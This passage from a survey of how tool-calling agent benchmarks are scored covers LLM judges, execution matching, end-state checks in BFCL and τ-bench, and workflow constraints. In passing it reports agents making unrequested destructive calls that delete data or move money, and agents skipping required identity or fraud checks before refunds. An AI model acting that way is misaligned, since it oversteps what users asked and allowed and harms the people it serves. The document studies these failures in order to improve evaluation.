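The judge that Xu and colleagues use in PluginEval first matches the tools in the model's calls with those in the reference by exact name, and records unmatched tools as errors in tool selection. It then sets aside pairs in which either call has no arguments. For the remaining pairs, it decides whether the arguments mean the same thing and gives a short reason. The judge may use the request to interpret the reference, but it may not add requirements or accept a call only because it looks plausible.

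Three people then checked 300 of its verdicts. The table gives the share that each reviewer agreed with.

| Judge's verdict | Cases | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Missed a tool | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spurious call | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argument error | 100 | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| All | 300 | 96% | 97% | 94% |

The overall agreement figures are raised by the third of cases that concern missed or spurious calls, which need little more than a comparison of names. On the other 200 cases, agreement was between 91.5% and 95.5%. Xu and colleagues say the reviewers verified the judge's verdicts. If the reviewers saw each verdict before forming their own view, a blind test would probably have shown somewhat lower agreement.

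Agarwal and colleagues had a much worse experience with the judge they rejected, which often passed calls with subtly wrong values. In their table of rejected designs, they give no error rate and do not say whether the model was given the reference call. Their data also differed in having many nested arguments, and they found the judge particularly unreliable on structured output.

The two reports seem to conflict, but they measure different things. Xu and colleagues' audit shows how many of the calls that passed were wrong. Someone worried about subtle errors wants to know how many of the wrong calls passed. Let $A$ be the share of requests that the judge marks correct and $a$ the share of those that a reviewer considers wrong. Let $E$ be the share that the judge marks as argument errors and $c$ the share of those that the reviewer confirms. If every disputed pass is an argument error, the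 judge passes this share of all calls with wrong arguments:

$$\frac{aA}{aA + cE}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, $A$ is 67.6% and $E$ is 18.5%. Reviewer 1's figures of 5% and 93% then imply that 16% of calls with wrong arguments would pass. Reviewer 2's figures give 4%, and reviewer 3's give 17%. These estimates are rough because they depend on between one and five disputed calls in a sample of 100 and assume that the sample is typical of Claude's calls. Still, two of the three make "often" quite believable, even for a judge that agrees with people 96% of the time.

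Errors in the two directions largely cancel, so they have little effect on Claude's overall score. Correcting the score for each reviewer's disagreements gives between 65.5% and 68.4%, compared with the reported 67.6%. A judge like this can be good enough for an average over thousands of requests but too unreliable to decide whether one particular order is right. Agarwal and colleagues needed a label for every answer because they used the labels to train their router.

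Agreement figures also don't transfer easily from one task to another. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance alone. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, tested three judges on 300 agent runs from several benchmarks and found kappas of 0.91 to 0.95, close to the 0.97 between two people. But in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which deals with reports on disasters, one judge's kappa fell from 0.76 on reports by professionals to 0.47 on reports by machines. The judge and the task were the same, and only the kind of text had changed. A developer who relies on a judge for dates should therefore audit it on dates.

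### Running both calls

Running the calls shows whether the tool treats different arguments the same way, so no one has to guess. If `get_weather` returns the same forecast for "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida", a checker can accept either without a rule that equates "FL" with "Florida".

It is not enough that a call runs. Xu and colleagues' pipeline for building PluginEval therefore gave each candidate reference call $z$ that ran a weighted sum of two scores, one for its arguments and one for its result $o$:

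$$s = \lambda_{\text{arg}}\, S_{\text{arg}}(z) + \lambda_{\text{out}}\, S_{\text{out}}(o), \qquad \lambda_{\text{arg}} + \lambda_{\text{out}} = 1.$$

Without these content checks, false positives rose from 0% to 78% among candidates for the benchmark's answer key, so the 78% is not an error rate for grading models. The 0% is probably too low, because human reviewers rejected 3% to 4% of the finished items they sampled. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct call, since a weather request for the wrong city also runs without errors.

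Comparing the call's result with that of the reference call is a much stronger test, but different calls sometimes return the same result. Two hotel searches for different weeks both return an empty list if the hotel is full in both. Text-to-SQL researchers dealt with the same problem by running each query on several databases. An evaluator can do the same with a simulated tool by running each call in several situations. If a wrong call matches the reference's result in a share $c$ of possible situations, and the situations are independent, it matches in all of $k$ situations with probability $c^k$. With $c = 0.2$ and $k = 5$, that is about 0.03%. Choosing situations that distinguish the calls can help even more, such as one where the hotel has rooms in only one of the two weeks.

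Equivalent calls can also return different results. A flight search may return a new session code each time, and prices may change between runs. A checker then has to compare only the fields that matter, and someone has to select those fields for each tool.

Live tools cause further trouble because the world changes after someone writes the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a BFCL question about who was the richest billionaire in April 2025 from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The reference answer is Zhang Yiming, but a live search returned an outdated ranking headed by Zhong Shanshan, and the model gave that name. In another run, the search results had no text previews. The model tried to read Forbes's pages, but the site blocked access. The same model answered correctly when it had a fixed snapshot of the relevant pages.

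A snapshot makes results repeatable, but it contains responses only to calls that its makers anticipated. If it has a response for "New York" but none for "NYC", a correct call can still fail because of its wording, which is the problem that running the call was meant to solve.

The most serious limitation of judging a call by its result concerns calls that change something. A benchmark should not buy real shares, and many services offer no test version. Even in a simulator, comparing responses may reveal little, because `place_order` could return the same "order accepted" for "Buy" and "Sell". To tell them apart, the checker would have to look at the account afterwards, as BFCL does for its multi-turn tasks.

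### ComplexFuncBench

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these methods. Its 1,000 travel requests use 43 functions from Booking.com and need about five calls each. The checker goes through the following steps.

| Step | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Tests the function's name, the required parameters and the types | Sends the model a specific error message, so that it can try again |
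| Pairing | Uses embeddings to pair the model's calls with the most similar reference calls | Determines which calls to compare |
| Rule matching | Accepts identical calls | Settles exact copies without running anything |
| Response matching | Accepts calls that return identical responses | Accepts an omitted default, such as `adults=1` |
| Judge | Asks GPT-4o whether the calls are equivalent | Accepts "NY" for "New York", or a longer name for the same airport |

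Using embeddings only to pair calls is sensible because each pair must still pass one of the later tests. Two calls with similar account numbers might be paired, but pairing alone cannot make a wrong call count as correct. A bad pairing can still cause a correct call to be rejected.

A call passes if any of the last three steps accepts it, so their order affects the cost of checking but not the verdict. Exact copies never reach the judge, which saves money. But the judge can still declare two calls equivalent when they return different responses. Each added step reduces false rejections but can only increase false acceptances. Zhong and colleagues give examples of what each step accepts but no counts, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on GPT-4o.

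Two of the judge's instructions are risky outside this benchmark. One treats `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` as equivalent because the order of parameters can differ. This works for addition, but swapping the arguments of `transfer(48210, 48219)` would reverse a payment. The other treats a location as the same with or without its country. In one of the benchmark's examples, a search for Sydney returned airports in Australia and Nova Scotia, and GPT-4o's draft solution then looked for flights from both. Human annotators deleted the Canadian airport so that only one correct path remained. They did this throughout the benchmark, so a missing country is much less dangerous there than with a live tool.

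When the checker accepts a call, the model receives the stored response to the reference call. If the checker accepts "NY" where the reference has "New York", the model gets the same search results as if it had written "New York". This keeps later calls comparable, but the model also gets the right response when the checker accepts a wrong call.

### A sequence of checks for one call

Scoring is safer when each argument goes only through the tests that suit it, and when the result of running a call takes precedence over a judge's verdict. Suppose a user wants a quiet hotel room in New York for one person, for two nights from December 12, 2026. The tool only searches for hotels, its `adults` argument defaults to 1, and its `wishes` argument takes free text.

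| Argument | Reference call | Model's call |
|---|---|---|
| `city` | "New York" | "NYC" |
| `arrival` | "2026-12-12" | "2026-12-12" |
| `nights` | 2 | 2 |
| `adults` | 1 | omitted |
| `wishes` | "quiet room" | "a room away from street noise" |

1. **Schema.** The checker tests the tool's name, the required parameters, the types and any documented formats. It has to do this on the original values, because removing punctuation first would hide an error such as "20261212". The model's call passes.
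2. **Normalized match.** The arrival date and the number of nights match, and the omitted `adults` equals the documented default. For identifiers, amounts and fixed choices such as "Buy" and "Sell", this step is final, and a different value is wrong however similar it looks.
3. **Execution where it is safe.** Only `city` and `wishes` are still open. The checker runs the reference call twice, once with "New York" and once with "NYC", and leaves everything else unchanged. If both versions return the same hotels for several dates, the tool treats the names as equivalent. An error or a different list of hotels means that the model's value fails.
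4. **Judge for free text.** The judge sees only the request and the two versions of `wishes`. It should accept the model's wording here and reject "a room near the nightlife".

The third step changes one argument at a time because the different wording of `wishes` could otherwise alter the search results and hide that the tool understands "NYC".

The third step is unavailable for a tool that acts and has no simulator. If a booking tool's documentation doesn't say whether it accepts "NYC", the call should be scored "unresolved", and a benchmark can report such calls separately. If 820 of 1,000 calls are accepted and 30 are unresolved, the model's accuracy is between 82% and 85%, assuming the other checks made no errors. A person could then review only the 30 unresolved calls.

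## Scoring a sequence of calls by its steps or by its end state

Most tasks take more than one call. A benchmark can compare an agent's calls with a stored sequence, or it can run them in a simulator and compare the end state with the one the reference calls produce. Comparing steps needs no simulator, but it rejects valid solutions that the benchmark's makers didn't write down. Comparing end states accepts many of these solutions, but it can also pass an agent that took steps along the way that no user would want.

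### Comparing the steps

Suppose the user in the stock example asks in one message to put Omega Industries on the watchlist and buy 150 shares at the market price. The reference then has four calls: (1) `get_symbol_by_name`, (2) `add_to_watchlist`, (3) `get_stock_info` and (4) `place_order`.

Let $R$ be the reference sequence, with $m$ calls, and $P$ the agent's sequence, with $n$ calls. Let $k$ be the largest number of pairs of matching calls, with no call in more than one pair. Let $L$ be the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of calls that occurs in both sequences in the same order, possibly with other calls in between. The usual scores are

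$$\text{exact sequence} = \mathbf{1}[P = R], \qquad \text{any order} = \mathbf{1}[k = m = n],$$

$$\text{LCS score} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{k}{m}.$$

Arora and colleagues define precision and recall in this way. The table applies all five scores to five runs of the stock task.

| The agent's calls | Exact sequence | Any order | LCS | Precision | Recall |
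|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 (looks up the price before using the watchlist) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 (orders at a guessed price that happens to be right, then looks it up) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 (looks up the price twice) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, then sells | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second run is fine and the third succeeded by luck, but both get the same result on all five scores. To tell them apart, a scorer needs to know which calls depend on which. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) represents a reference solution as a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that uses its output. In this example, the other three calls use the ticker, and the order call also uses the price. Only three of the 24 possible sequences respect these dependencies: 1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4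 and 1-3-4-2. A score that accepted only these three would pass the second run and fail the third.

A graph of this kind still allows only one set of calls. Arora and colleagues let a benchmark list several valid routes and score each run against the route it fits best. They call the resulting score optimistic, because the software selects the route after the agent has made its calls.

*NESTFUL* (2024), a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, reports both a sequence score and an execution score. The sequence score, full sequence matching, requires every function and argument to match the reference sequence. The execution score, win rate, gives 1 if all the calls are valid and running them produces the reference answer. If the user wants (2 + 3) × 4 and the reference adds first and then multiplies, a model that computes 2 × 4 and 3 × 4 and adds the results also gets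 20, so it scores 1 on win rate but fails the sequence match. Win rate can also credit a wrong calculation, since a model that adds 2 and 2 when it should multiply them still gets 4. A gap between the two scores can therefore include both valid alternatives and wrong calls that happen to produce the right answer, much like the gap between text match and execution accuracy in text-to-SQL.

### How errors multiply

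Errors compound across calls as they do across the arguments of one call. If a model gets each call right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, it gets all $n$ calls right with probability $p^n$. At 95% per call, all ten calls in a sequence match about 60% of the time, and all twenty in a longer one about 36%. A model needs about 99% per call to get all ten right in 90% of tasks.

False rejections multiply in the same way, so a strict checker that lowers scores by a few points on single calls can lower them far more on long tasks. On BFCL's single-turn items, its checker rejected about 3% of the answers that the more lenient checker of Agarwal and colleagues accepted. A checker that wrongly rejected 3% of correct calls would reject 26% of correct ten-call sequences.

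Agents can also repair their mistakes, which $p^n$ leaves out. If an agent notices and corrects a share $r$ of its errors, it completes the task with probability

$$\big(p + (1-p)\,r\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.5$, a sequence of ten calls succeeds 78% of the time instead of 60%. An exact-sequence score does not reflect this improvement, because the failed call is still in the record.

### Reference history or the agent's own history

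The value of $p$ depends on what the agent sees before each call. In one design, the benchmark shows the model the reference calls and their results up to a certain point and scores only its next call. A mistake lowers the score on only one step, and the benchmark needs no simulator. But the model never has to deal with its own mistakes, and it has to continue somebody else's plan. In the stock task, a model that looks up the price right after the ticker scores 0 on that step, because the reference calls use the watchlist first.

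In the other design, the agent works from its own calls and their results. A wrong ticker in the first call can then spoil everything after it, as it would in real use, but the agent also has a chance to notice the error.

In Agarwal and colleagues' evaluation on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, the agent runs on its own history within a turn, but each new turn starts from the reference history and state. BFCL's conversations average about 3.7 turns, so if turns failed independently, GPT-5.4's 77.3% accuracy per turn would correspond to about 39% per conversation.

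*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 39.1% on 151 whole conversations from BFCL's base category, in which the user supplies everything the agent needs. The close agreement with Agarwal and colleagues' result is partly luck, because the two setups differed. Agarwal and colleagues' software required a tool call in every request, so a model could not stop to ask the user a question. Liu and Han's setup allowed questions, and GPT-5.4's official score rose considerably when they told it not to ask any.

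### BFCL's end-state comparison

BFCL simulates eight services for these conversations, among them a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and a car. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, describe the checker from its source code. It creates two copies of each service with the same starting data, then runs the agent's calls for the turn on one copy and the reference calls on the other. Two tests follow:

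- **State.** Every public attribute of the agent's copy must equal the same attribute of the reference copy.
- **Results.** Everything that the reference calls returned in this turn must appear among the results the agent has received so far, in any order.

Let $S_t$ and $S_t^*$ be the two states after turn $t$, $O_t^*$ the results of the reference calls in that turn, and $O_{\leq t}$ all the results that the agent has received up to then. A conversation of $T$ turns scores

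$$s = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[S_t = S_t^*] \cdot \mathbf{1}[O_t^* \subseteq O_{\leq t}].$$

The checker skips turns for which the reference has no calls. A turn fails if the reference has a call and the agent makes none. Any conversation that exceeds the step limit also fails.

In the stock task, an agent that sells the shares or buys 1,500 fails the state test because the account holds a different order. An agent that correctly guesses the price of 457.23 places the right order but fails the results test because it never received the reply from `get_stock_info`. The results test therefore rejects some remembered answers, but it may also reject an agent that learned the same fact from a different function.

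Apart from these tests, the scoring doesn't restrict which calls the agent makes. Kovalenko and Redchych found a test of call order in the source code, but BFCL's developers have disabled it. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which trains models on these conversations, describes the same scoring behavior without relying on the source code. In its set-up, the agent loses points for extra calls that write data but not for extra read-only calls.

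### Failed calls in correct turns

When only the end state is scored, an agent can make a mistake, read the error message, try again and still pass. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of correct turns containing at least one failed call ranged from 12.3% for GPT-5.4 to 45.0% for the small Qwen-3.5-9B, with most of the other models between 25% and 30%. Exact-sequence scoring would have marked all of these turns as failures.

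The figures probably overstate how much repairing the models did. Because the software required a tool call in every request, seven of the eight models kept calling tools until they reached the 21-call limit. GPT-5.3-chat, for instance, repeatedly used the file system's `echo` command to report its answer. Some failed calls may therefore have come after the model had finished the task. Kimi-K2.5's figure is less affected because its interface did not enforce the requirement. The model ended 97% of its turns itself, after a median of three calls, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call.

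The same requirement can also cause a correct turn to be scored as a failure if one of the surplus calls changes the state. The method also depends on a working simulator. In 98 of the 745 turns with long contexts, every model failed before its first call because rebuilding the file system from its saved state produced a duplicate-file error.

### What happens on the way

An agent passes BFCL's state test even if it deletes and recreates a file or reads the same inbox four times. Kovalenko and Redchych wanted a score that reflects such calls. They first ran all 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after each call to find which ones write data. Two people and two language models then judged which of those functions are destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on a vehicle. The final list of 24 functions includes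 every one that any of the four judged destructive.

The scorer replays a recorded run and counts destructive calls that the reference does not make, along with repeated writes, redundant reads and failed calls. Its ranking of 11 open models was almost the same as BFCL's (rank correlation 0.98). But the leading model lost 14.5 points to unrequested destructive calls, and surplus steps used 2% to 28% of input tokens, depending on the model.

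Some of those 14.5 points may come from harmless alternatives to the reference's calls. The scorer counts a destructive call as unrequested if the reference doesn't use that function in the same turn. An agent that moves a file by copying it and deleting the original would fail the conversation if the reference uses the move command. The rule is meant to catch careless agents, but it makes the score depend partly on the reference's route, which end-state comparison was supposed to prevent.

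*Prefix Executability* (2026) replays BFCL runs prefix by prefix (the first call, then the first two, and so on). A developer who does this can see at which call a run went wrong, which the final state alone does not show.

BFCL's scripted user creates a different gap in scoring. Two of the four multi-turn categories remove a function or a piece of information from one turn, and the benchmark's task definition asks the model to request what is missing. Liu and Han point out that the reference for this turn is empty, so the checker skips it. The model therefore gets no credit on that turn for asking and no penalty for guessing, for instance, which stock to buy, although the guess may leave the wrong state for later turns. If the model asks again after the information arrives, perhaps to confirm the ticker, the script does not answer and the conversation fails.

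Liu and Han paired such turns with the same turns from the base category, where nothing is missing. On 223 pairs, they measured how often each of seven models acted when it had what it needed and how often it held back when it didn't. A model that always acts would average 50% across the two rates, as would one that never acts. GPT-5.4 came first with 80.7%, but its official score on the same incomplete conversations, 32.7%, put it sixth. The next five models were within five points of its average, with overlapping confidence intervals. Adding one line that told GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but caused no detectable change in its ability to tell the two situations apart. A low multi-turn score on BFCL can therefore mean that a model is cautious.

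### The Forethought review

In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check whether failed conversations from BFCL's fourth version were in fact correct. Forethought is their system, in which five small fine-tuned models and a set of fixed checks work out the tool calls and pass a record of that work to a larger model. The annotators overturned a verdict if the agent reached the same scored state by another valid path, differed from the reference only in formatting, or carried out set-up steps that the reference omits. The table compares five base models with and without Forethought on the base category. "Overturned" is the share of failed conversations that the review changed to passes, calculated from the two scores.

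| Base model | Alone: automated | Alone: reviewed | Overturned | With Forethought: automated | With Forethought: reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 29% | 73.0 | 91.5 | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 17% | 70.5 | 89.0 | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 69.5 | 22% | 64.0 | 90.0 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 28% | 70.5 | 87.5 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 | 56.0 | 28% | 67.0 | 85.5 | 56% |

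The review also reversed at least one ranking. Haiku 4.5 with Forethought trailed Claude Opus 4.7 alone by 73.0 to 77.0 under the automated score, but led it by 91.5 to 85.5 after the review.

For every base model, the share of failures that the annotators overturned was at least twice as large with Forethought as without it. The annotators may have judged Forethought more leniently, and Bhat and colleagues do not claim that they were independent of its development. But Forethought also checks prerequisites before each task, so it may make more of the extra set-up calls that BFCL counts as errors. Kimi K2.6's results offer some support for this second explanation. With GEPA, a competing method that optimizes prompts, its score rose from 70.0 to 87.5, almost as much as with Forethought. The researchers had tuned GEPA on the same synthetic examples that they used to build Forethought, so both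 methods may have taught the model similar behavior.

Bhat and colleagues don't publish the number of corrections for each system, but readers can work out net totals from the scores. The category has 200 conversations, so a rise of 18.5 points means 37 more passes. Readers can't tell which conversations those 37 are or how many fall under each kind of fault. The review also covered only failures, so agents that passed by luck or by doing nothing kept their points, and scores could rise but not fall.

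Annotation time is another reason for caution. The Forethought paper reports about 89 annotator-hours, the same total that Vaghasiya and colleagues, an overlapping team, report for their audit of 496 tasks. The automated scores imply roughly 1,700 failed conversations on this benchmark across the paper's 20 configurations. If the 89 hours covered all of them, annotators spent about three minutes on each, compared with eleven minutes per task in the audit. The figure may refer only to the audit, in which case the time spent on the later review is unknown. To their credit, Bhat and colleagues treat the automated scores as primary and say that their claims don't depend on the review.

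### Which rule rejected the examples

Bhat and colleagues attribute the rejections to BFCL scoring exact call sequences and intermediate state. The claim about call sequences conflicts with Kovalenko and Redchych's reading of the code and with Agarwal and colleagues' report that the checker never compares the agent's intermediate calls with the reference. All five printed examples can be explained without a rule about sequences.

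| Task | What the agent did differently | Rule that probably rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Price and book a flight (two examples) | Looked up the airport codes and logged in to the travel service | State, because logging in sets an attribute |
| Post a tweet that names two files | Checked the login status first, then posted the same file names and hashtag | State, if the text of the tweet differed at all |
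| Search the folder ResearchDocs for "draft" | Opened the folder and searched from inside it | Results, if the search returns paths relative to the starting point |
| Find a support ticket | Listed all the user's tickets instead of fetching ticket 1 | Results, because a list differs from a single record |

The airport lookups and the status check only read data, so they should not lower the score. Liu and Han, who classified BFCL's functions from their source code, report that logging in sets an attribute. The other entries are inferred from the two tests, and someone with the logs could confirm them quickly.

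Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 conversations from the same category, 25 of which BFCL had failed. The checker labelled 20 of these failures as state mismatches and five as turns without a call. None failed because of the order of the calls. Some state mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action, while others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the task.

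The end-state comparison thus still uses exact match. The text of a tweet is an attribute of the simulated service, so one extra comma makes the end state differ from the expected one. BFCL's single-turn checker removes commas from strings and lowercases them before comparing them, and the multi-turn checker could do the same for free text.

Some of the verdicts on the examples are also open to question. In the first flight example, the user supplies an access token, which a login normally returns, so the extra login may have been unnecessary. Bhat and colleagues, however, describe it as a step that the booking requires. In the folder example, the agent finds the same files but ends up in a different folder. BFCL's state test ignores this change because the current folder is stored as a private attribute, but a command in the next turn could act on the wrong folder. The ticket example is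 the clearest false rejection, because the agent received the ticket the user wanted along with the others.

### Database comparison in τ-bench and τ²-Bench

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem with a company's tools. The customer responds to what the agent says, so runs of the same task can go quite differently, and a fixed list of calls would match few of them. τ-bench therefore scores the agent by comparing the final database with a goal state, as Arora and colleagues describe.

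The benchmark also introduced a measure of reliability. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the chance that $k$ trials picked at random all succeeded is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 21%. The more familiar pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, would be 100% for $k = 4$. A developer who wants to automate refunds should use pass^k, because each customer gets only one trial.

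τ²-Bench, the successor, combines the database check with assertions about the agent's actions and about what it tells the customer. Vaghasiya and colleagues traced its false rejections to two sources. One is the text that the agent's reply must contain, which caused the rejection of the correct $708 total for the remaining flights. The other is the database check, which compares hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from all the data, and changing any field changes it. It cannot tell a misspelled note from a cancelled order.

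In one false acceptance that Vaghasiya and colleagues report, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The task passed because the agent left the database unchanged, which matched the expected state. They count this as a benchmark error, but the handover may have been acceptable. An expected state without any returns suggests that the task's author did not want the agent to make them, perhaps because the store's rules forbid it. The paper also files the flight example under the retail domain, so its descriptions of individual tasks need checking against the original files.

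End-state scoring still has a general weakness in how it handles agents that do nothing. When the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that understood the rules and refused gets the same score as one that gave up. A grader can distinguish them only by looking at the conversation or the record of calls.

### Checking only the parts that matter

Comparing whole states assumes that every field is relevant. *Tool-Veritas*, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose, instead lists conditions that the state must meet after each turn, such as that a certain file exists or a calendar has a certain event. With $m_t$ conditions $g_{t,j}$ for turn $t$, the state $s_t$ passes if it meets all of them:

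$$C_{\text{state}}(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{m_t} \mathbf{1}[g_{t,j}(s_t) = 1].$$

A language model judges only what such conditions can't express, such as whether the agent explained a cancellation properly, and its judgment cannot override a failed condition. The agent may correct a failed call before the turn ends, and the benchmark records first-attempt successes separately from repaired ones. Developers can see how much of a score depends on repairs, which neither an exact-sequence score nor a plain end-state score shows.

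The experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts (95.5%), and all 19 disagreements were false rejections. This is higher than the 80% agreement the same team found for BFCL, but the tasks and models were different, and the team was testing its own benchmark.

Many real services have no simulator with a state to inspect, so some benchmarks use a language model to judge the whole run, which is much less repeatable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one such benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks, and got scores between 57.9% and 76.8%. Part of the spread came from variation in the agent's runs, but the judge also wrote new criteria for each task every time. Experts disputed 29 of the 95 verdicts they examined.

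Conditions on the end state can also miss errors, because they cover only what somebody thought to list. If the only condition is that the user has a seat on the morning flight to Boston, an agent that books the seat but also cancels the user's hotel would pass. Kovalenko and Redchych describe AppWorld, which tests the final database of nine simulated apps and also looks for unintended changes. For the Boston trip, one condition would check for the new booking and another would check that every other reservation is still there.

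## Scoring whether an agent follows a prescribed workflow

A shop may require an agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The check usually changes nothing in the shop's database, so if the agent skips it and the customer happens to be genuine, the database still ends in the expected state and end-state comparison passes the run. This is a false acceptance, because the shop needs the check for customers who are not genuine.

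An agent can break rules like these without getting an error message. A refund tool, for example, may well run even if nobody has verified the customer, so nothing prompts the agent to go back and check. By contrast, an agent that skips a price lookup has no price to put into its order, so it has to guess.

### A workflow as a set of constraints

A workflow consists of steps and rules about them. Order constraints specify which steps must come before others, conditions specify when a step is required or forbidden, and data dependencies specify where an argument's value must come from.

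Suppose a shop's refund procedure has five steps:

| Step | Call | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | `verify_identity(customer, code)` | Confirms who is asking |
| B | `get_return(order)` | Shows the price paid and whether the item has arrived |
| C | `check_fraud_flag(customer)` | Shows whether the account is under investigation |
| D | `get_refund_history(customer)` | Shows earlier refunds |
| E | `issue_refund(order, amount)` | Pays the money back |

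In a workflow where step A must come first and step E last, but B, C and D can come in any order, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 valid sequences. Exact-sequence scoring against a single reference accepts only one of them. If agents chose evenly among the six, it would reject five out of six correct runs. The actual share is probably smaller, since a model given the steps as a list will tend to follow the list's order. With five free steps instead of three, there would be 120 valid sequences.

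The same workflow can be written as constraints:

1. B, C and D come after A.
2. E comes after B, C and D.
3. E happens only if the identity is confirmed, the item has arrived, the account has no fraud flag, and the customer has had fewer than three refunds this year.
4. The amount in E equals the price that B returns.
5. E happens at most once.

An agent that does nothing breaks none of these rules, so the score also needs a test of the outcome. Let $G$ be 1 if the run ends with the right decision and 0 otherwise. With $m$ rules, the score is

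$$s = G \cdot \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{rule } j \text{ holds}].$$

If the right decision is to refuse, the scorer can also require the check that justifies the refusal, such as the call that finds the fraud flag. Otherwise, an agent that gives up without checking could pass.

The next table scores three runs for a customer who paid $60 and meets every condition.

| Run | Exact sequence, names only | Exact sequence with arguments | End state | Order constraints only | All rules and the outcome |
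|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D, E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D, E (no fraud check) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E, but refunds $80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column scores all three runs correctly. Exact matching with arguments rejects the harmless reordering, and end-state comparison passes the run without the fraud check. Scores based only on the names or the order of the calls pass a refund that is $20 too high.

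The results test in BFCL's multi-turn checker would catch the missing fraud check, but it ignores order within a turn, so an agent that paid first and ran the fraud check afterwards could pass.

Constraints, like conditions on the end state, cover only what somebody thought to list. If the shop forgot the fifth rule and tested only whether the customer had received a $60 refund, an agent that issued the refund twice would pass. A reference sequence rules out the second refund even if nobody anticipated it.

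### Agent WARPP

In *Agent WARPP*, Mazzolenis and Zhang (2025) tested customer-service agents on five tasks in banking, flights and hospital billing, with 50 invented customers per task. Their system first shortens the workflow to the branches that apply to the customer, so an agent helping someone whose account is active never sees the instructions for suspended accounts. They ran it with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

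The correct path depends on the customer and on what the tools return, so a program generated a new set of reference sequences for each combination of model and system. This handles branches, but each customer still has only one accepted sequence. In the flight-booking workflow, the agent searches for flights before it looks up visa rules. The visa lookup needs only the two airports, so an agent could do it first without harm, but it would fail the exact match. But order matters a great deal in the cancellation workflow, where the agent has to tell the customer the fee before it cancels the flight.

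The most complex task, taking a hospital payment, had a workflow that uses 19 tools. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent. The LCS score depends on the order of calls, while tool F1 compares only which tools the agent called. The last column gives the share of argument values that match the reference.

| System | Exact sequence | LCS | Tool F1 | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
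| One agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls | 16 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 76.2 |
| Several agents, full workflow | 16 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Several agents, shortened workflow | 56 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Dividing the work among several agents raised the LCS and argument scores by about ten points each but did not change exact match. Shortening the workflow then raised exact match by 40 points and LCS by only one. A developer who looked at only exact match or only LCS would conclude that one of the changes had almost no effect.

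For GPT-4o, shortening the workflow raised exact match from 18% to 56% but lowered the LCS score from 96.7 to 91.7. A run that matches exactly has an LCS score of 100, so the average for the remaining runs must have dropped from about 96 to 81, which means they deviated further from the prescribed workflow.

With the full workflow, GPT-4o's imperfect runs missed only about 4% of the reference calls on average. Missing one call out of 19 would be more than 5%, so some of these runs probably contained every reference call in the right order and failed because of an extra call. The exact-match score is the same whether the extra call was a repeated insurance lookup or a second charge to the patient.

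Mazzolenis and Zhang also define ordered and any-order scores for the handovers between their agents, but omit these from their main results tables. The gap between exact match and LCS scores is small on simpler tasks. On flight bookings, the full system reached 96% exact match and an LCS score of 99.2. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones would presumably score higher.

### Benchmarks of written procedures

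Companies call a written workflow a standard operating procedure, or SOP. *FlowBench* (2024), an early benchmark of agents that work from such documents, found that flowcharts offered the best compromise between performance and user experience. It used GPT-4-Turbo to judge several of its metrics. More recent benchmarks mostly use programs to check the agent, but they check quite different things.

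*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) turns procedures drafted by industry experts into 2,411 tasks, such as classifying dangerous goods or verifying a business. An agent gets the procedure and a set of simulated tools. A program compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and records the tool calls without scoring them.

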